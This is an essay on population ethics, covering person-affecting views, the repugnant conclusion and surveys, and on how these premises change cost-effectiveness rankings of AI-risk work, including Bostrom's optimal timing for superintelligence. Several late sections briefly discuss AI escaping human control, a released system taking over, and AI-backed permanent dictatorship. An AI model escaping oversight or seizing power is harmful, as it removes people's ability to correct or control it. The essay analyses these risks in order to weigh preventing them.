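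Thornley compares the last result to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waiter came back to say there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

The last result is probably the one a narrow theorist should accept, because complaints can explain it. If we could create both people, Amy can complain about getting 1, since she could have had 10. If we do create both, Bobby can complain about losing 90. Nobody can complain if we create Bobby alone. These complaints give the theorist a reason to change the choice, whereas Morgenbesser had no comparable reason to change his order.

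This still has odd consequences. In *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023), Thornley imagines that we choose by moving a lever, which jams after its first movement so that we can no longer create both. Creating Amy alone was wrong before the lever jammed, but on the narrow view it is now permissible.

Wide views avoid this problem because they don't allow us to choose Amy over Bobby. Thornley challenges them with a case called Two-Shot Non-Identity. We first decide whether to create Amy at level 1, and later decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. On any person-affecting view, either choice is permissible in each decision taken separately. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we produce the result that wide views forbid when we choose between the two directly.

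Thornley objects to wide theorists who permit the sequence by imagining two levers, one that creates Amy and one that prevents Bobby from existing. On this view, we may pull one lever and then the other, but pulling both becomes wrong if somebody ties them together so that we must pull both or neither. Thornley thinks that tying the levers together can't make this moral difference.

If the theorist instead forbids the sequence, then what we may do now depends on choices we made long ago. For example, a friend who once declined to have a very happy child would act wrongly by having a slightly less happy one today, even if this child's life would be wonderful.

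One reader of Thornley's working paper suggests that whether it is wrong to have a worse-off child depends on what the parent knows in advance. Suppose a man knows he has two batches of sperm, one of which will produce a child blind in one eye. If he wants only one child, he should not use that batch. If he learns about the healthy batch only after the birth, he was unlucky but did nothing wrong. Thornley replies with the case of someone who knows from the start that they could have a child at welfare level 101 now or one at level 100 decades later. If they decline the first opportunity, the reader's view seems to forbid them to take the second.

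Lukas Gloor, commenting on EJT's post, rejects the demand for a complete theory. Gloor argues that someone may care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, and follow only minimal rules about everyone else, such as not having an unhappy child when a happier one was possible with almost no sacrifice. Common-sense views about parenthood similarly tell parents what not to do without identifying the best family to have.

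Thornley's cases are consistent with the slogan only if permissibility depends on which other options are available, or on when and how we choose. Thornley prefers to conclude that we are sometimes required to create happy people. This wouldn't oblige anyone to become a parent, because having children affects the parents' own lives and other people's. The duty would apply if, for example, we could press a button to create a flourishing society far away that would never affect anyone else.

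### Reasons that depend on existence

Frick's defence of the asymmetry begins with promises. If I promise to water a neighbour's plants, I have a reason to water them. But I have no reason to make promises just to increase the number of kept promises, and I have a reason not to make a promise I know I will break.

Frick thinks our reasons to make people's lives go well work the same way, because they are conditional on those people existing. We have reason to ensure that if someone exists, their life goes well. We comply equally well by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and we fail only if we create a miserable person. Frick adds that when we are going to create one person or another, we should choose the one whose life will go better. This makes the view a wide one, so Frick has to deal with the two levers.

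Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise this account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but even they call it more plausible than earlier ones. The comparison with promises is open to doubt, though. The point of keeping a promise is to meet an obligation that we would not otherwise have had. A happy life also contains things that are good for the person who lives it, and many people are glad to have been born.

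Frick also argues that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival, since humanity may be valuable as an end in itself. That would be a reason to prevent extinction separate from the happiness of future individuals. It need not be twice as strong if twice as many people would live.

### What it costs to count every good life

Impersonal views have their own difficulty, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so their world is better. The same holds however good the lives in the smaller population are, as long as the larger population is big enough.

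Thornley's thesis derives the conclusion from two assumptions, without relying on simple addition. The first is that a life adds value to a population whenever it is good for the person living it. The second is that enough lives that add value can together outweigh any other population.

We could reject the first assumption by setting a critical level, say 5, which a life must exceed before it adds value. Each life at level 1 then subtracts 4, so a hundred such lives subtract 400, while one terrible life at −100 subtracts 105. It would therefore be better to add one person in torment than a hundred people whose lives are slightly good. Alternatively, we could reject the second assumption and hold that no quantity of minor pleasures outweighs goods such as autonomy or meaning. Thornley objects that we would then have to either treat a slight difference in quality somewhere in a gradual series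 of lives as more important than any difference in numbers, or accept a radical kind of incomparability between populations.

Pummer objects to what total utilitarianism would demand of people alive today. If we must always maximise total welfare, we may have to let everyone now alive suffer enormous losses so that the far future contains 10^40 happy people instead of 10^20. This objection is weaker against someone who accepts (c) as a claim about value but thinks there are limits to what we must sacrifice.

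### Futures full of suffering

Someone who accepts the asymmetry can reject (c) and still have strong reasons to care about the far future. If a government with advanced technology could stay in power indefinitely, or if people repeated factory farming on a much larger scale, enormous numbers of people or animals might have lives not worth living. The asymmetry gives us a reason to prevent each of those lives. 80,000 Hours concludes that even a firm believer in a person-affecting view might accept a form of longtermism that prioritizes preventing large-scale suffering.

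The asymmetry can lead to a conclusion its defenders don't want. Any long future will probably contain some miserable lives. If those lives count against that future and the happy ones don't count in its favor, we seem to have a reason to prefer that nobody exists. Pummer answers that happiness can justify creating people without requiring it. Defenders of the asymmetry need some answer like this if they want to work against terrible futures without favoring a future with no people.

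### What surveys have found

Most people in surveys don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality, though philosophers often call it intuitive. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In two of them, participants judged that creating new happy people was good and creating new unhappy people was bad. Stijn Bruers, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, summarises the finding as people thinking that adding a happy person is as good as adding an equally unhappy one is bad. Bruers has only weak confidence in this symmetry, and expects people's answers to change depending on which other populations they can choose from.

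An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears supports the same conclusion. Spears described a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that a life full of suffering and a life full of happiness would both be morally relevant. Only 15% thought that the suffering mattered but the happiness didn't.

People do seem to give suffering more weight when they judge a whole population. Caviola and colleagues divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of a thousand people, some with constant feelings like falling in love and the others with constant feelings like being tortured. On average, this group said that about 76% of the people had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The other group imagined a world where everyone had both kinds of feeling at different times, and said that people had to be happy about 75% of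 the time. Participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than love. To allow for this, the researchers returned to the world divided between happy and unhappy people, gave another 356 participants a scale running from −100 to +100, and varied how strong the feelings were:

| | Mild suffering | Extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Mild happiness | 65% happy | 82% happy |
| Extreme happiness | 62% happy | 72% happy |

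Participants still wanted a clear majority of happy people in every version. They were stricter about creating a world themselves. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, cites a study in which people wanted about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

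These surveys are weak evidence about whether it is good that more people come to exist. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred to add suffering people to a world where the existing people suffered even more, because this raised average welfare. After reflection, participants gave more weight to total welfare. The researchers also asked mainly which outcomes are better, so someone could agree with most participants and still think nobody has a duty to create happy people.

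### Acting without knowing which view is right

Partly because of the repugnant conclusion, 80,000 Hours remains uncertain about (c) and gives existing people somewhat more weight than those who might never exist, though it doesn't say how much more.

We can put a number on this by weighting each view by our confidence in it. Suppose someone is 60% confident that creating a happy life is as good as giving the same amount of welfare to an existing person, and 40% confident that it is worth nothing. They would value the new life at 60% of the benefit to the existing person. Like partiality towards the living, this discount is a fixed multiple, so large numbers of future people can still outweigh it. 80,000 Hours calculates that if eight billion people live in each century for the next 500 million years, there will be forty quadrillion future people. Even someone with 1% confidence in the impersonal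 view would count them as equivalent to 400 trillion existing people, which is 50,000 times the number now alive.

That calculation assumes that we can measure the stakes on both views in the same unit, which a defender of Narveson has little reason to accept. Someone could instead divide their money and effort between the views in proportion to their confidence in each. If they were 60% confident in the impersonal view, they would spend 40% of their budget as a person-affecting view recommends, however many people might exist in the future.

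## What the claim changes in ranking AI risk

How much these disagreements matter for AI depends on the numbers. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. That is the same reduction per unit of money as in an example from *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021), where £1 billion of grants cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%.

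### One programme under several moral views

Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today would expect the programme to save 800,000 lives, at $12,500 each. Counting future people as well, with 100 million births a year for ever and pure time discounting at 3% a year, adds the equivalent of 3.3 billion present people (100 million divided by 0.03) and lowers the cost to about $8,800 a life.

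Without discounting, the answer depends on how many future people we expect. Greaves and colleagues propose a cautious estimate of 100 trillion. They assume that 10 billion people live in each century, and they give humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. They leave out settlement of other solar systems, which would raise the number enormously. Even this estimate brings the cost down to about $1 a life.

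| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per life if the cut in risk is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 800,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| Also future people, discounted at 3% | 1.1 million | $8,800 | $880 |
| Also 100 trillion future people, undiscounted | 10 billion | $1 | $0.10 |

Bed nets against malaria are the usual comparison. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death prevented, a little less than the $5,000 GiveWell estimated in 2021.

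The nets therefore beat the AI programme if only present people count, or if future people count at a 3% discount. If 100 trillion future people count in full, the AI programme wins by a factor of about 4,000. But if the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.01, it beats the nets even when only present people count.

If only present lives count, AI safety work breaks even when it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or one chance in 3,300. If 100 trillion future people also count, the break-even point is about one chance in 40 million. Between those two figures, the ranking depends on the moral premise. Above the first, AI safety ranks higher whether or not future people count. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of extinction, so two people who agree completely about future people may still disagree about which project to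 fund.

### How many future people to expect

The estimate of 100 trillion is open to challenge even if every future person counts fully. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that surviving one danger leaves humanity exposed to all the later ones. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected number of further centuries is:

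(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

If the risk stays at 10% a century, the expected future is nine centuries. With 10 billion people in each, that is 90 billion future people, about a thousandth of the cautious estimate. The invented programme would then cost about $1,000 a life, still less than bed nets. If it cut the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, it would cost about $10,000 a life, more than bed nets.

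Thorstad recalculates an earlier study's estimates of what it costs to save lives by preventing pandemics. On the most favourable of the study's three models, biosecurity spending cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, and the spending lowers that risk only in our own century, Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. Thorstad also notes that standard demographic models give a significant chance of a world population well below one billion, which would further reduce the expected number of future lives.

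The higher longtermists estimate the lasting risk of extinction to be, the less value they can assign to getting humanity through this century. To claim both that the risk is high now and that the expected future is vast, they need what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, the view that the risk is high today but will soon fall to a permanently low level.

The risk would have to fall very far, because a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years requires a constant risk of less than one in a million per century. However, longtermists don't have to believe the risk will fall this far. If they think there is one chance in a thousand that it will become negligible, and otherwise expect only 90 billion people, their expected total is still about 100 trillion. Almost all of that total comes from a scenario they consider very unlikely, so people who distrust decisions based on small chances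 of enormous benefits will give it less weight.

### What a government could justify without future people

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs:

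1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses for the value of preventing one death is $7 million, which makes these lives worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

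About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost of the measures. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. The size of the cut is the weak point, because they defend it as plausible without deriving it from evidence about each measure.

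The invented AI programme easily passes this test. It would cost $10 billion and save 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth about $117 billion after the same discounting. Yet bed nets would save more present lives for the same money. The two tests give different results because the American government will pay millions of dollars to prevent one American death, while a donor can prevent a death in Congo for about $4,100. Someone who rejects the longtermist premise may therefore rank the programme high or low, depending on how they weigh present people in different countries.

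Shulman and Thornley also argue that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. At $7 million a life, the 10 billion expected lives in the table's last row would be worth $70 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would remove it from office.

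They add that such a policy would reduce risk only a little further, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones have less risk left to remove. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of destroying civilisation if it spreads. The total risk is 1%. Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the second removes only a quarter of a point. A strong longtermist can answer that even a small further reduction is worth a great deal when 100 trillion lives depend on it, so the democratic objection is more important.

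Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, denies that longtermism overshoots. People who think everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace don't conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens, and Ord sees no reason why equality across time should be different. He also thinks that on many moral views extinction is especially bad for reasons other than the number of future lives, such as our debt to past generations. He suggests a long-term spending target of about 1% of world output. Shulman and Thornley reply that such arguments may avoid overshooting but don't establish how much risk reduction a government should demand for each $1 billion.

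They see one role for longtermism in public spending. Shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation would save few people alive today, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject them. But if Americans cared enough about the far future to pay $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on shelters.

### When to launch superintelligence

The premise can also change which policy is best. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when we should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only people alive now count. Bostrom assumes that without it they will live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching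 raises life expectancy whenever:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be about 33%.

Launching now or never aren't the only options, since waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. But people keep dying while we wait. Bostrom calculates the delay that maximises the life expectancy of existing people as:

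t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if we launch today, and r is the rate at which research lowers it (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work, but a similar calculation shows how much that view changes the best delay before launching AI. On that view, if the future population is large enough, almost all that matters is the chance that humanity survives. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until a successful AI launch removes them. The table compares the best delays when research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year.

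| Risk if we launch today | Best delay, existing people only | Best delay, future people included |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

If only existing people count, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. If future people also count, we should wait until the risk falls to about 0.9%, even though many people alive today would die in the meantime.

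The first set of delays also depends on other assumptions. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress means a short wait is enough. Discounting later years of life lengthens the delay, unless life after the launch would be so much better that an impatient person would want it to start sooner. Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest once developers can study the finished system. The best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

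Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that the person-affecting stance is not one to endorse, all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible view.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom argue for haste without taking responsibility for the argument. Haggstrom also objects that the calculation mostly ignores what people want. Few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and Haggstrom thinks nobody should take that gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

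The objection about preferences is the stronger one, because it applies even if only existing people count. Many of them want their grandchildren to have children and humanity to continue, and extinction would defeat those wishes in a way that ordinary deaths do not. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young also want their parents to live. That reply covers only relatives who already exist. Bostrom also points out, correctly, that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but this doesn't show how much risk their citizens would accept.

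Better medicine would also weaken the case for haste. Bostrom acknowledges that if treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, people could wait much longer for AI to become safe.

### Lasting regimes and values

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so present people already have a strong reason to prevent it. The premise makes a larger difference to the ranking of disasters that are survivable but permanent, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power indefinitely. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it falls into a hole and stays there. AI systems could produce a permanent state like this because people may give them great influence, and because copies of their code can outlast any one machine.

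Suppose two regimes are equally bad in every year, but one lasts a hundred years and the other ten thousand. The difference would hardly affect people alive today, since nearly all of them would be dead before the shorter regime ended. The longer regime is about 5% worse at a pure discount rate of 3% a year, but a hundred times worse if welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.

This comparison depends only on claim (b), which is why Greaves and colleagues recommend work on giving AI the right values even to people with person-affecting views. People with narrow versions of those views may resist this recommendation, because a different regime would change who is born.

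We know less about how to prevent outcomes such as permanent dictatorship. 80,000 Hours is generally less confident in efforts to improve the course of the future than in efforts to prevent extinction. So even if far more is at stake in preventing a permanent dictatorship than a temporary one, a programme to prevent it could still be a poor use of money.

### Whether AI minds count

The figures so far count only humans. 80,000 Hours thinks we should potentially care about digital beings too, if they can feel pleasure and pain. On that view, AI systems with welfare would count as future people for the purposes of claim (b). Under claim (c), it would also be good to create more of them if their lives are happy.

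In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacks the second idea. If AIs could be much happier than humans on the same resources, giving them nearly everything would maximize total welfare, even if humans died out. The essay cites a proposal by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to give such beings 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. It also describes a distinction some researchers drew between risks to all intelligent life originating on Earth and risks to humans specifically. A future of blissful AIs without humans would be a disaster only in the second sense.

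Hendrycks worries that utilitarians at AI companies may take chances with human survival, without claiming that they want humans to die. For example, if voters decided to keep AI under human control permanently, a utilitarian might see this as a terrible loss of future happiness and release a system that could take over.

One reply is that an AI that escapes human control may pursue goals unrelated to anyone's welfare, so even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has reason to make AI safe first. We also don't know whether AIs can have welfare, or whether their lives would be good. If there were a 10% chance that AIs would replace the lost human future with an equally good one, the invented programme's cost per life would rise only from $1 to about $1.11.

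The unwelcome conclusion doesn't show that impartiality is wrong, either, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality required of them. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. Critics worry that this could justify favouring people of one's own race or nation, though Hendrycks denies it.

The objection is strongest against people who accept (c), count AI happiness equally with human happiness, and believe we must always maximise the total. Someone who accepts only (b) can give full weight to every AI that exists and still see no reason to replace humans with happier beings. Even someone who accepts (c) can believe that humans have rights that nobody may violate to create a better future.

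### How 80,000 Hours ranks AI

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours puts risks from advanced AI at the top, including loss of human control and the use of AI to concentrate power. The organisation replaced its separate categories with a more unified ranking, according to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Its site now lists loss of control first among its core problems and extreme concentration of power second. Engineered pandemics and war between great powers come next, ahead of factory farming, global health and climate change. The moral status of digital minds is listed separately under emerging priorities.

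The ranking depends on more than the number of future people. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most there. On neglectedness, 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, that is, on getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human authority.

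80,000 Hours says that preventing an AI catastrophe is a top priority "in large part" because of future generations, but adds that most people alive today would benefit too. Someone who counts only present people could therefore still rank loss of control above global health, if $10 billion of work lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.03 percentage points. They would find it harder to justify ranking extreme power concentration second, because much of the harm from a lasting dictatorship would fall on people not yet born.
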